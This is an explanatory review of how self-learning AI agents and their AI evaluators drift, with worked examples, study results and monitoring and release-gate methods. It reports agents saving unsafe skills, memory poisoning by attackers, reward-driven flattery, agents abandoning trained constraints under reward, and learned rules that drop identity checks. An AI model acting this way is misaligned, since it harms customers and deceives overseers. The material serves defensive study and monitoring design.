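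One study tested 21 combinations of an agent and a method for learning skills, all with the same base model. Every combination saved unsafe skills, and 15 later caused harm in a new session of harmless tasks. Learning helped with ordinary tasks in 15 combinations but increased the harm from malicious tasks in 17. An operator who chose a method only by how many tasks the agent completed could easily pick a dangerous one.

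### Small changes and growing tool libraries

Drift can also come from combining changes that would each be harmless alone. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI mentions separate improvements to the use of feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. As an invented example, suppose training scores each reply by a weighted average of a main reward and the user's rating. An honest reply gets 0.9 from the main reward and 0.5 from the user, and a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. The honest reply scores higher as long as the main reward has more than about 57% of the weight. If that weight starts at 80% and three changes each lower it by ten percentage points, the honest reply still scores higher after any two changes, but all three lower the weight to 50% and the flattering reply scores higher.

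Gradual drift can also last. Zhao and colleagues tested agents every 20 steps as they added memories of harmless tasks. The agents began completing harmful tasks more often early on, and no model returned to its original level of safety. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports that agents in artificial test environments gradually abandoned their trained constraints when breaking them repeatedly earned high rewards.

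Tool libraries may be especially prone to this kind of accumulation. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) argues that these libraries work like a ratchet. An agent writes a tool to solve a problem, saves it because it works, and uses it again later. If the tool is also dangerous, nothing in this process removes it. If each new tool independently has a 2% chance of a hidden flaw, a library of 50 tools has a 64% chance of containing at least one flawed tool.

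In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, an agent wrote a tool that removed names, telephone numbers and other personal details from customer records. The agent later used it on medical records, where the tool left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. Across 25 pairs of tasks, in which an agent could write a tool for the first task and reuse it in a riskier second task, eight models behaved unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. Liu and colleagues found rates between 24% and 56% for the 11 newer models. These experiments show that reuse can cause harm, but a sequence of two tasks is too short to show what happens as an agent's library of tools grows.

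By default, tool libraries only grow, but an operator can limit the number of tools, delete old ones, or redesign those that fail too often, as Memento-Skills does. Choosing what to delete is harder. A tool that completes every task but leaks data has a perfect success rate, so a rule that removes failing tools will keep it.

### What stress tests say about ordinary use

A reasonable objection is that researchers designed many of these experiments to produce failures. Shao and colleagues wrote misleading memories by hand, as did Liu and colleagues. In Mao and colleagues' tests, an attacker supplied half the tasks the agents learned from. One of Shao and colleagues' prompts for simulated interactions tells an evaluator playing a customer to give a high score only if the sales representative lies.

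Such tests estimate how often a system causes harm once it has a misleading memory or receives a malicious request. The frequency in ordinary use also depends on how often those situations arise:

frequency of harm = P(risky situation) × P(harm | risky situation)

If one request in 10,000 asks for malicious code, 100 in a million do. At the rates from Shao and colleagues' coding experiment, successful attacks would rise from about one of those 100 to about 21, which is a large relative increase but affects few requests.

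The refund problem could be far more common because it doesn't need an attacker. Once the memory links refunds with high ratings, an ordinary question, such as one about the exchange policy, is enough to trigger it. How often real ratings create that link is unknown, because none of the memory experiments followed a commercial service with real customers.

Experience can also make agents safer. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and rewrite their own instruction files. They then gave one agent's revised file to four models and tested them with 30 hidden malicious instructions. The attacks succeeded less often against all four models, and the success rate against the most vulnerable one fell from 53% to 33%. The improvement probably came from the many Moltbook posts that discussed security.

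The evidence from deployed products is narrower. The Composer and GPT-4o incidents show that badly designed rewards can affect real products, though in both cases the developer was changing the model's own weights. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate and severe risks became more common in rated Claude conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the people who gave ratings may also have changed over that period, so this does not measure drift. Overall, the evidence gives operators good reason to test for these failures but no reliable way to predict how often they will occur.

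### Which remedies worked

When the reward was wrong, the remedy was to correct it or to go back to an earlier model. OpenAI first changed GPT-4o's instructions to reduce the flattery, then restored the previous version, which took about a day. Researchers have tried several other measures:

| Remedy | Effect | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a coding agent to treat memories as references, not rules (Shao and colleagues) | Successful attacks fell from 20.6% to 13.1% | The rate without memories was 0.6% |
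| Warning agents about unsafe outside code (Liu and colleagues) | Gemini 3 Pro's rate of adopting malicious code fell from 95% to 3% | Doubao's rate fell only from 88% to 83% |
| Storing memories of refusals (Zhao and colleagues) | Harmful tasks succeeded much less often | The agent completed fewer harmless tasks |
| Mixing safety examples into training on user feedback (Williams and colleagues) | Harmful behaviour fell only slightly | The models did better on safety tests, which could hide the problem |
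| Removing conversations that an AI judge flagged before training (Williams and colleagues) | Somewhat better than adding safety examples | Some models learned subtler manipulation |

Reminders in the prompt are easy to add but unreliable. In Liu and colleagues' replication, a reminder eliminated GPT-5.2's unsafe responses in sales but had no effect in customer service. Two other models became less safe in sales with the reminder.

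Changing the store itself worked better in Mao and colleagues' tests. Their method, SafeEvolve, works as follows:

1. When the agent proposes a new skill, a critic model scores its risk and marks the unsafe passages.
2. Another program may delete those passages or narrow a rule that is too general, but it can't add anything. The repaired skill replaces the original only if it still loads and has a lower risk score.
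3. When a new task arrives, the system ranks the stored skills by their usefulness and their risk.
4. If a task ends in harm, every skill the agent retrieved for it gets a mark against it. The system retires skills that collect too many marks.

In new sessions of harmless tasks, SafeEvolve cut the rate of harm from 21.3% to 4.0%. The agent also completed fewer of those tasks, because some repairs removed steps it still needed. A variant that tests each repaired skill on harmless tasks before accepting it cut harm by 16.0 percentage points and kept task completion within 1.3 points of the unprotected system. However, the last step depends on recognising harm, and a shop might learn about a data leak months later or not at all.

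Chen and colleagues note that most studies test whether a defence blocks harm immediately, and few check whether the problem returns when learning resumes. If the shop in the refund example restored last month's memory store, its log would still contain thousands of well-rated refunds. Unless the shop removes or reweights those records, the system will learn from them again at the next update.

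## When the measurements drift

Operators usually detect behavioural drift by watching scores, but a score can also move while the system stays the same. Suppose an AI judge marks the shop's replies from 0 to 1, and the weekly average falls from 0.80 to 0.70. The replies may have got worse. But the company that hosts the judge may have switched to a stricter version, or customers may have started asking about a product the judge has little information about. The staff who supply the reference scores may have raised their standards. The filter may also have changed which conversations enter the log, so the test now uses harder ones. Changes like these in the judge, the questions, the reference scores or the filter can also raise the average and hide a real decline.

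### When the judge changes

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, write a judge's score for an item x as

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) is the judge's assessment of the item on separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty, w is the weight on each criterion, b is the judge's general leniency, and g turns the total into a score. If a new version of the judge changes only b, all the items move in the same direction and the operator can recalibrate the scores. If w changes, some items change rank, so the operator has to score them again. If g becomes nearly flat, almost every item gets the same score, and recalibration can't recover the differences.

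To see which of these happens in practice, Zhang and Yang had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals with the same prompt. They measured shifts in standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely scores spread:

| Change of judge | Shift on 48 selected proposals | Shift on a wider pool | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
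| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

Newer judges were therefore not consistently stricter. Gemma's average shift on the wider pool was small and could be chance, but the shifts were larger for the weakest and strongest proposals. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third.

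The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the pool the same score. It still wrote specific reasons for each proposal and listed more defects for flawed proposals than for sound ones, so a person who read only its explanations might not have noticed that the scores had bunched together. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread. The change of version accounts for 14 percentage points of the 59% turnover in the selection. The rest occurs even when the same version scores the proposals twice.

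Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge with about 200 calls on selected items before relying on it. The operator checks first whether the scores have bunched together, then whether their order has changed, and last whether the average has moved. They applied this test to the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and found that the new judge was 0.45 standard deviations stricter but still distinguished good proposals from bad. On the wider pool it was 0.73 standard deviations stricter, so the small test underestimated the shift.

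*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges, including four successive releases of the commercial model MiniMax. According to Zhang and Yang's summary, the only reliable gain in accuracy came from replacing a very small Qwen model with a somewhat larger one.

### Anchors and running tests

An operator who knows that the judge has changed can run such a test, but a provider may change a rented judge without notice. Checking with another AI judge may not resolve the uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, warns that using models to evaluate models adds uncertainty unless the scores are anchored to human judgments or real task results.

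Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, presents a way to tell whether the product or the judge has changed. It uses an anchor set, a fixed collection of old items with human scores that never change. The monitoring works as follows:

1. A cheap judge scores every new item.
2. A strong judge, which costs eight times as much per call, scores a random sample of the new items.
3. The main test combines both sets of scores to check whether quality has fallen more than 0.05 below its normal level, separately for each topic and criterion.
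4. At every fifth item, the current strong judge also re-scores one randomly chosen anchor.
5. The anchor test checks whether the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores has changed since monitoring began.

The anchors are old replies, so a bad update to the shop's assistant can't affect them. Apart from chance, only a change in the judge can set off the anchor test.

Both tests are e-processes, which are running measures of the evidence that something has changed. An e-process starts at 1 and can't fall below zero. After each observation, the program multiplies it by a number that would average at most 1 if nothing had changed. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with €1 and bets at fair odds that something has changed. If nothing has changed, the gambler can't make a profit on average with any betting strategy.

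This is why the operator can check an e-process after every item. Suppose the program raises an alarm as soon as the evidence reaches 40. If nothing has changed, the evidence averages at most 1 across runs, whenever the program stops. If it reached 40 in more than one run in 40, the average would exceed 1. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 1/40, however long the monitoring lasts, a result known as Ville's inequality. The 5% error rate of an ordinary test holds only for one planned check, and each further check adds to the chance of a false alarm.

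For the anchor test, Li rescales the gap between the two scores so that it lies between 0 and 1:

g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

Let q be the average of g when monitoring starts. After each anchor, the evidence that the judge has become stricter is multiplied by

1 + λ(q − g)

and the evidence that it has become more lenient by 1 + λ(g − q). The number λ is the size of the bet. The program has to choose it before it sees the anchor's new score, because otherwise it could always bet on the winning side. With R criteria there are 2R of these processes, so keeping the total false-alarm rate below α requires a threshold of 2R/α.

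Suppose the shop uses one criterion and accepts a 5% false-alarm rate. The threshold is 2/0.05, or 40. At the start the judge agrees with the staff on average, so q is 0.50. Then the provider installs a version that scores every reply 0.10 lower, which makes g 0.45. With a bet size of 1, each anchor multiplies the evidence by

1 + 1 × (0.50 − 0.45) = 1.05

Since 1.05⁷⁵ is about 38.8 and 1.05⁷⁶ is about 40.8, the alarm comes after 76 anchors. If every fifth item is an anchor, that is 380 items.

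Real gaps vary, which slows the alarm slightly. If g alternated between 0.35 and 0.55, the average would still be 0.45, but the alarm would take 83 anchors instead of 76. Doubling the bet would cut the original 76 to 39, but an anchor that pointed the other way would then erase twice as much of the accumulated evidence. Li's program sets the bet from earlier gaps.

### Who gets the blame

A stricter judge can also set off the main test, since it lowers the scores of new items. Li therefore uses a guard window, a number of items W during which an anchor alarm can still overrule a main alarm:

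- If neither test has raised an alarm, the verdict is that nothing has changed.
- If the anchor test raises an alarm before the main test, or no more than W items after it, the verdict is that the judge has changed.
- If the main test raises an alarm and the anchor test does not do so within W items, the verdict is that the system has changed.

With W set to 300, a main alarm at item 1,000 and an anchor alarm at item 1,200 lead to the verdict "judge". If the anchor alarm came at item 1,400, the verdict would be "system". The verdict is also "judge" when both the judge and the system have changed, because a changed judge makes the main alarm unreliable. The shop would then have to fix the judge and check the replies again, since the replies might be worse too.

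Li tested the method on streams of 1,200 items, with the change after item 300. The main dataset was HelpSteer2, which contains AI assistants' answers rated by humans on five criteria. The strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 30% of the new items, and Li used 200 anchors.

When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced the judge, the anchor test raised an alarm in all 60 runs, typically about 500 items after the change. A second table, which compares detection methods, gives 97% for the same change, probably because it excludes two alarms that came before the change. No run attributed the change to the system, but this was partly guaranteed because the new judge was more lenient and the main test detects only falling scores.

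A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it lowered the scores of new items too. Li ran 60 streams in which only the judge changed and 60 in which the answers also got worse. The method correctly reported a changed judge in 110 of the 120 streams with W at 300, and in 91 with W at 50. On a second dataset, of text summaries, it was right in all 120 with W at 300, because the strict prompt lowered those scores more and the anchor alarm came sooner. The Gemini replacement was harder to detect on that dataset, and the method detected it in 50 of 60 runs.

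The method's reliability depends heavily on the number of anchors. In another experiment, Li lowered the judge's scores and compared 200 anchors, one at every fifth item, with 50 anchors, one at every twentieth. With 50 anchors, the main alarm usually went off long before the anchor alarm, and the method wrongly attributed the drop to the system in 48 of 60 runs. It never made this error with 200 anchors. A team with a small anchor set could therefore withdraw a good update.

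Li also tried a common alternative, which reruns a standard z-test on the most recent anchors each time a new anchor arrives. It raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the e-process.

At Li's prices, monitoring 10,000 items cost roughly $10, about 64% of the $15.60 it would cost to have the strong judge score every item. The wider guard window raised the cost to about $11. A version that cost 21% as much as scoring every item missed most real declines in quality, and even the full version missed 17 of 60 declines on HelpSteer2. The costs exclude paying people to score the anchors, and all the streams came from stored datasets rather than a live service.

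### What an anchor set misses

The anchor test tracks the average gap for each criterion, so a change in the judge that affects only one topic is hard to detect. Suppose a tenth of the shop's anchors concern refunds and the judge becomes 0.10 stricter on refunds only. The average of g falls by 0.005, compared with 0.05 if the judge had become that much stricter on every topic. With the bet from the earlier example, the alarm would go off after about 740 anchors, or 3,700 items.

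A judge can also change without moving the average gap. This could happen if it became stricter on weak replies and more lenient on strong ones, as Gemma 4 did, or if it gave every reply the old average score. The shop can catch both changes by also comparing the order and spread of the anchor scores, as Zhang and Yang recommend.

The human scores can also go out of date. If the shop extends its return period from 30 to 60 days, an old reply that refused a refund on day 45 was right when staff scored it but would be wrong now. A judge with the new policy in its prompt will disagree with the old score, and the anchor test will show this as a change in the judge. Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically.

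An anchor set also doesn't measure how well the judge scores cases unlike those in the set. If the shop starts selling electric bicycles, the judge may score replies about battery safety inaccurately while still agreeing with staff on every old anchor. The main test doesn't help much, because it treats the strong judge's scores as correct.

### New traffic, same judge

*PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) studies "judge drift", the loss of agreement between a fixed judge and people as the conversations change. The PromptOps system keeps the judge model fixed and updates its prompt. It stores the judge's scores with the human scores, determines when the prompt needs changing, and writes a new one using some of the stored cases. The paper tests some methods that rewrite the scoring instructions and others that choose better examples to show the judge.

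The test used online shopping conversations in German and English, which people had scored from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. Each stream had 500 conversation turns, and the mix of human scores changed abruptly after turn 214. Prompt updates were due after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, so the judge went about 50 turns with the new mix before the next update.

In one type of stream, GPT-5.4 nano was the judge and a method that rewrites the scoring instructions updated its prompt. The judge's average error was:

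| Part of the stream | Error | Compared with the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the change | 0.37 | 58% lower |
| Just after the change | 0.66 | 12% higher |
| After the last update | 0.52 | 25% lower |

The percentages imply that the original prompt's error fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6 when the traffic changed, so the new conversations were easier for it, and only the updated prompt did worse on them. The updates had probably fitted the judge too closely to the earlier conversations, although Kleinkop and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. A method that chooses examples was much steadier with another judge, Gemma 4. Its error stayed between 0.53 and 0.57 throughout, but was never as low as that of the best methods before the change.

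In all 12 combinations of judge and method, the advantage over the original prompt shrank just after the change. All 12 were ahead again by the end, though most had not regained their earlier lead. Updating the prompt whenever recent errors were high, rather than on a schedule, reduced the rewriting method's overall error from 0.53 to 0.47 but required more updates.

The system received an accurate human score immediately after every turn, which a shop would rarely have. Staff might score 50 conversations a week, and a new kind of question could then trigger the alarm only if it appeared in one of those 50. The experiment also used only one dataset, with three samples of each type of stream.

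Updating the judge's prompt also changes the judge, so if the shop's average rises from 0.75 to 0.80 after an update, the replies may be no better than before. The shop should re-score the anchors with each new prompt and start a new baseline. It should also keep the anchors out of the cases used to write the prompt, or the judge may agree with staff only on the anchors.

### When people's standards move

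Both methods treat human scores as the reference, but people revise their standards too. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) reports that people who graded a model's outputs changed their criteria in response to what they saw, and calls this "criteria drift". *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also reports that people added criteria about formatting and readability after seeing some outputs. The paper leaves open whether their standards had changed or they were reacting to those particular outputs.

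One way to measure such changes is to have people score the same item again. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas from 0 to 10 in two rounds, usually a few weeks apart. Each round contained six AI-generated ideas and, without the researchers' knowledge, the same human-written idea. Between rounds, the team adjusted the program that selected the AI ideas to match the researchers' first ratings.

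The AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second round, but the unchanged idea scored 0.44 points higher. Subtracting each person's change on the unchanged idea turned the AI ideas' gain into a loss of about 0.16 points.

The evidence for a general shift in standards is weak, since the rise of 0.44 could be chance. The corrected result is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.77 to +0.45, so the new selection may still have helped a little. It is more certain that individual ratings are noisy. A researcher's rating of the same idea would have to change by about 4.4 points before one could be confident that the researcher's opinion had changed. To find out whether its staff have become stricter, the shop needs many repeated ratings from staff who don't know which replies they have scored before.

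When standards do change, rewriting the judge's instructions may not be enough. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 health conversations by reversing the scoring criterion and leaving the answer unchanged. A judge that followed the criterion should have reversed its verdict every time, but the judge reversed it for 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and a few may have been faulty even though the researchers checked them by hand. Those faults are unlikely to explain most of the failures. After changing its returns policy, the shop should test the judge on replies that were right under the old policy and wrong under the new one.

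### When the component chooses the test cases

Even when the judge, the standards and the flow of requests stay stable, the component can change the test by changing what enters the log. For example, acceptance rates can rise because a filter shows fewer suggestions. Setting aside a random part of the log for testing doesn't solve this problem. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) explains that systems usually split recorded cases at random into training and test sets, so the component has influenced both.

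*PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a live example at the image-sharing company Pinterest. A small model that reads images and text scores items that simpler programs can't classify. Items with a low score pass automatically, and people review the rest. The new model passes 42% of the items it scores, compared with 20% for its predecessor, and is estimated to let through a slightly smaller share of low-quality items. But people see only a random sample of the items that pass, so Gao and colleagues have to correct for the missing labels.

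The shop could make the same correction. Suppose its filter passes 800 drafts and holds 200. Staff review all the held drafts and find 40 bad ones. They also audit a random 10% of the passed drafts and find 2 bad ones among those 80. In these labels, the filter missed 2 of 42 bad drafts, or about 5%. But each audited draft represents ten passed drafts, so the filter probably missed about 20 of 60 bad drafts, or 33%. This is inverse propensity scoring again, with the chance of an audit as the propensity. It works only if the shop has recorded that chance. The 33% is also very uncertain because the audit found only two bad drafts.

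Training on a distorted log can do more damage than testing on it. In an offline experiment with Pinterest's data, Gao and colleagues retrained a model on examples it had visibly got wrong. When that version passed half of the items, it missed 72% of the low-quality ones, compared with 16% for a version retrained on a random selection.

The distortion can also make a good component look bad. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated a model that warns doctors when a blood test has a predictable result. If doctors skip those tests, the only results left to check the model against are the ones that were hard to predict. The model's measured ability to rank results fell as much as 20% below its true value, enough for a hospital to withdraw a useful tool. They corrected this by withholding a random 5% of the warnings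 and counting each of those cases 20 times.

### Drift checks in a live system

Most of the evidence on judge drift comes from replayed data. One exception is MOSS, which has been checking product recommendations, search results and offers at the US retailer Target for more than six months. Every four hours, it samples recommendations and has the model o3 score how well they fit, from 1 to 10 (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026, *MOSS*). Scores of 3 or below trigger an alert for staff to review.

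MOSS also stores the average score and the share of low scores for each type of recommendation, and uses them for two drift checks. The first compares the latest run with the past seven days and issues a warning if the average has dropped by 1.5 points or the share of low scores has risen by 15 percentage points. It also flags a sudden rise of two points, because a fault in the data is more likely than a sudden improvement. The second looks for slow decline by comparing the past seven days with the past 30, and issues a warning if the average has dropped by one point or the share of low scores has risen by ten percentage points.

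Those thresholds allow a lot of gradual drift. If scores fall at a steady rate, the seven-day average matches the score from about 3.5 days ago and the 30-day average matches that from about 15 days ago. A fall of two points a month would put the two averages only about 0.8 points apart. That gap would not trigger a warning, although the share of low scores might.

These checks also can't distinguish a worse product from a stricter judge, since both lower the scores. Nesen and colleagues intend them to be used alongside regular re-scoring of a fixed set, which is what Li's anchors are for. The fixed set can reveal a changed judge even when production scores look normal, and the history can reveal a change in production between re-scorings.

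Another reason to check a replacement judge carefully is that a prompt tuned for the old judge can make the new one much less accurate. The researchers had adjusted their scoring prompt to suit o3. With the original prompt, GPT-5 ranked a suitable recommendation above an unsuitable one 84% of the time. With the adjusted prompt, it did so 53% of the time, hardly better than chance.

MOSS's alerts about individual recommendations have led staff at Target to two confirmed faults. In one, the recommendation system had filled gaps in its recommendations for a children's board book with an adult horror novel and other unsuitable titles. In an offline comparison on 99 products, a newer set of recommendation algorithms reduced the share of low scores from 41.6% to 9.8%. Nesen and colleagues have not yet measured how quickly the drift checks detect a change or how often they raise false alarms.

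## Testing an update before and during release

Checks like Target's detect a bad update only after it has reached customers. A release gate is a series of tests that an update must pass before it serves everyone. The shop's gate could have six steps, much like the staged release that the survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes:

| Step | What it can catch | What it can miss |
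|---|---|---|
| 1. Save a snapshot of the whole system | Changes that nobody meant to release | Faults in the intended change |
| 2. Estimate the effect from old logs | A clear drop in average results | Effects of actions the old system never took |
| 3. Run fixed tests of capability and safety | Failures that someone thought to test for | Failures that nobody expected |
| 4. Run the update in shadow, without acting on its output | Unusual requests, crashes and slow replies | Customers' reactions |
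| 5. Release it to a small share of customers | Frequent complaints | Rare or delayed harm |
| 6. Release it more widely, or roll it back | Problems that appear only at scale | Anything the shop doesn't measure |

The snapshot should cover everything that affects a reply or its score, including the base model's version, the component, the prompts, the search index and the judge. Arize's *8 continual learning tools for AI agents*, a software vendor's guide, also lists the model's decoding settings and tools, and the survey adds permissions and approval policies. If the shop retrains its filter in the same week that someone edits a prompt, it must be able to rebuild each combination of filter and prompt to find out which change caused a rise in complaints. A shop that rents its base model can't save the weights, so it should rerun the old system alongside the new one instead of relying on last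 month's scores.

An off-policy estimate takes little effort and works best for a filter or router, which has only a few possible actions. The estimate should use records that were not used in training, because a component can do well on its training data just by memorising it. For a component that changes the wording of replies, the shop can run stored requests through both versions and have staff compare the results.

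An average score on the fixed tests can hide new failures. If an update fixes 30 of 1,000 test cases and breaks 20 that used to pass, the pass rate rises by one percentage point, even if all 20 concern identity checks. *AgentDevel* (2026), a system for improving agents, therefore counts fixes and new failures separately. It produces one candidate per round and either makes it the next official version or discards it. It counts fixes and failures on its training examples, so an operator would also need tests that nobody used during development.

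The shop should also set a separate limit for each risk, as *Test Before You Deploy* recommends, so that better product advice can't make up for worse handling of personal data. The safety tests need to include harmless requests as well as malicious ones, or a filter that refuses everything will pass every test.

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) combines checks on the content of replies with measurements such as response time and routing. Fixed rules turn the results on five dimensions into a decision to promote, hold or roll back the update. In the paper's case study, the gate caught severe failures early without slowing releases. However, the question bank kept changing, so pass rates from different months may not be comparable. The shop could keep part of its test set fixed and add new cases to the rest.

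In a shadow run, the new version answers live requests, but customers still receive the old version's replies. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow runs for high-risk medical uses because they can reveal unexpected kinds of question without putting patients at risk. They are less informative about long conversations, because customers respond to the old version's replies and the shop can't see how a conversation with the new version would have continued. The shop must make sure that the shadow version can't issue refunds.

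The small release shows how customers react. If the shop handles 1,000 conversations a week and sends 10% of them to the new version, a fault that affects one conversation in 100 has a 63% chance of appearing in the first week, while a fault that affects one in 1,000 has only about a 10% chance. The shop should decide in advance which results would trigger a rollback. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* mentions a business system in which alerts can suspend the agent automatically.

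### How many test cases a gate needs

Suppose the old version correctly refuses 99% of malicious requests and the new one refuses 97%. The fall looks small, but the new version fails three times as often. The shop wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, which statisticians call 80% power. It also wants no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of test prompts for each version is

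n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% power. This gives

7.85 · (0.0099 + 0.0291) / 0.0004 ≈ 765

With 765 prompts, the old version would fail about 8 and the new one about 23. With 100 prompts, the old version would fail one on average and the new one three, and the new version would do at least as well as the old one about 22% of the time.

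The formula assumes a separate set of prompts for each version. If both versions answer the same prompts, the shop can count how many results changed and may need fewer prompts. About 390 are enough if the update breaks 2% of cases and fixes none, and about 590 if it breaks 2.5% and fixes 0.5%. The prompts also have to differ in substance, because 765 rewordings of the same ten requests provide much less information than 765 different requests.

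### Small losses that add up

Suppose the gate allows a loss of up to one percentage point, and each of ten updates loses half a point. All ten pass, even if the shop measures them perfectly, and together they lower the refusal rate from 99% to 94%. More test prompts would not prevent this, because the gate compares each version only with the one before it.

The shop also has to compare every version with a fixed original. The same one-point limit would stop the third update, which brings the total loss to 1.5 points. The accumulated loss is also much easier to detect. Detecting a fall from 99% to 98.5% with 80% power takes about 7,750 prompts per version, but detecting a fall to 94% takes only about 210.

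The gate's mistakes also add up. A test with 80% power misses one harmful update in five. If ten updates are harmful and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 89%. Statisticians who study medical software call the resulting decline in performance "bio-creep". In the simulations in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), it occurred regularly under approval rules that did not guarantee an error rate. Two rules that controlled the error rate limited the decline and still let most useful updates through.

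*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that methods with those guarantees control errors over a series of updates only if the data always come from the same distribution. A shop is unlikely to meet this condition, because its traffic changes with the seasons and with every new product. When the shop adds test cases for a new product, it should also run the original system on them, so it has to keep that system working.

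### A record of every change

A comparison with the original shows how much the system has changed, but not which update caused the change or why the gate accepted it. Chen and colleagues propose keeping a transition record with five fields for each change. The shop's record for the lesson about changing delivery addresses could look like this:

| Field | What it stores | The shop's entry |
|---|---|---|
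| Substrate | Where the information is | A lesson in the memory store |
| Adaptation | The operation that changed it | Twenty conversations became one general rule |
| Violation | The safety condition that got lost | The rule leaves out the identity check |
| Exposure | Where the problem became visible | A thief redirected a parcel |
| Response | What can contain or repair it | Withdraw the lesson and enforce the check in the address software |

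If a gate stops a change before it takes effect, the record shows the blocked attempt but no harm, because none occurred. To compare changes over time, the shop also needs to store where the candidate updates came from, which version of the judge scored them and for what objective, evidence that the chosen change was permitted, and the rejected alternatives.

Comparing the rejected alternatives across records can reveal a pattern that isn't visible in any single record. Suppose that each week for ten weeks, the system chose a lesson without an identity check over one with a check, because customers rated the shorter conversations higher. Any one of those choices might look reasonable, but ten in a row show that the selection rule is removing identity checks. If the records show that the judge also changed in week six, the shop can't assume that a higher score from then on is an improvement.

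Chen and colleagues propose measuring the overall change with Boundary Drift:

BDₜ = d(b(A₀), b(Aₜ))

Here b is the list of a system's decisions on a fixed set of safety questions, A₀ is the original system, Aₜ is the current one, and d is a distance measure chosen in advance. This resembles the drift measure Abbas and colleagues propose, but it covers only safety questions and always compares the current system with the original. It also counts improvements and failures alike.

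Another proposed measure is the share of refusals, failures and corrections that the system keeps or consults when it chooses updates. If this falls from 30 of 40 to 4 of 40, the system is learning almost entirely from its successes and may lose information about the conditions under which those successes were safe.

They also derive when choosing useful updates makes a system riskier. Let β be how strongly the system favours updates that look useful. Then

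d E[risk] / dβ = Cov(risk, apparent usefulness)

The average risk rises with stronger selection only if riskier candidates also tend to look more useful. That could easily happen in the shop, because skipping an identity check saves time. Chen and colleagues therefore want the gate to check permissions first and rank only the remaining candidates by usefulness. They only propose the record and the measures, so there is no evidence yet of how well these detect drift in a live system.

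### An audit for guardrail tools

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, built a gate for tools that check whether an agent's planned actions are safe. Their system, EVOLVE, works as follows:

1. A model analyses the user's request and the agent's planned actions. If the risk calls for a tool, the model writes one in Python.
2. If the library already contains a similar tool, the system merges the two.
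3. The system runs the tool in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't affect anything else.
4. An auditor model checks the code and the test results for ten common types of security weakness.
5. If the tool fails, the auditor tries to repair it, up to three times. Only tools that pass enter the library.

With DeepSeek and GPT-4o as the base models, the audit found a weakness in more than 20% of new tools on average, and in half of the tools in one group. Auditing cut the share of risky tools from 44.78% to 8.20% for DeepSeek on programming tasks, and from 15.89% to 1.87% for GPT-4o on financial tasks. At a rate of 8.20%, a library of 50 tools would still contain about four risky ones.

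These figures may overstate the benefit. An AI judge scored the tools on the same ten types of weakness as the auditor, so the result is little evidence about other faults. The auditor also uses the same base model as the program that writes the tools, so it may overlook the same things.

It is also unclear whether the audit helped EVOLVE with its main task, detecting unsafe actions, because Yang and colleagues do not report a test without the auditor. A tool with no security weaknesses can still fail to detect a suspicious refund. EVOLVE detected unsafe actions better than four other systems in all 12 combinations of benchmark and model. Removing the risk analysis lowered its F1 score, which combines missed risks and false alarms, from 0.91 to 0.64, and removing the merging step lowered it to 0.89.

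In another test, a frozen library of tools raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 62.7% to 78.2%, mostly by reducing false alarms. The system had built those tools while working through the same 252 cases, so the gain on new cases could be smaller. A team that audits new tools should test each one on cases that weren't used to build it, as well as checking its code.

### A monitor with its own gate

A program that watches for drift may itself learn from feedback, and its updates then need a gate too. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a small example for coding agents. The program stores sentences that describe good ways of working and bad ones, such as putting a password directly into a file. It compares each user request with these sentences and adds a warning to the agent's context if the request is too close to the bad ones. Because it checks only the user's requests, it can miss bad behaviour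 by the agent that follows an innocent request.

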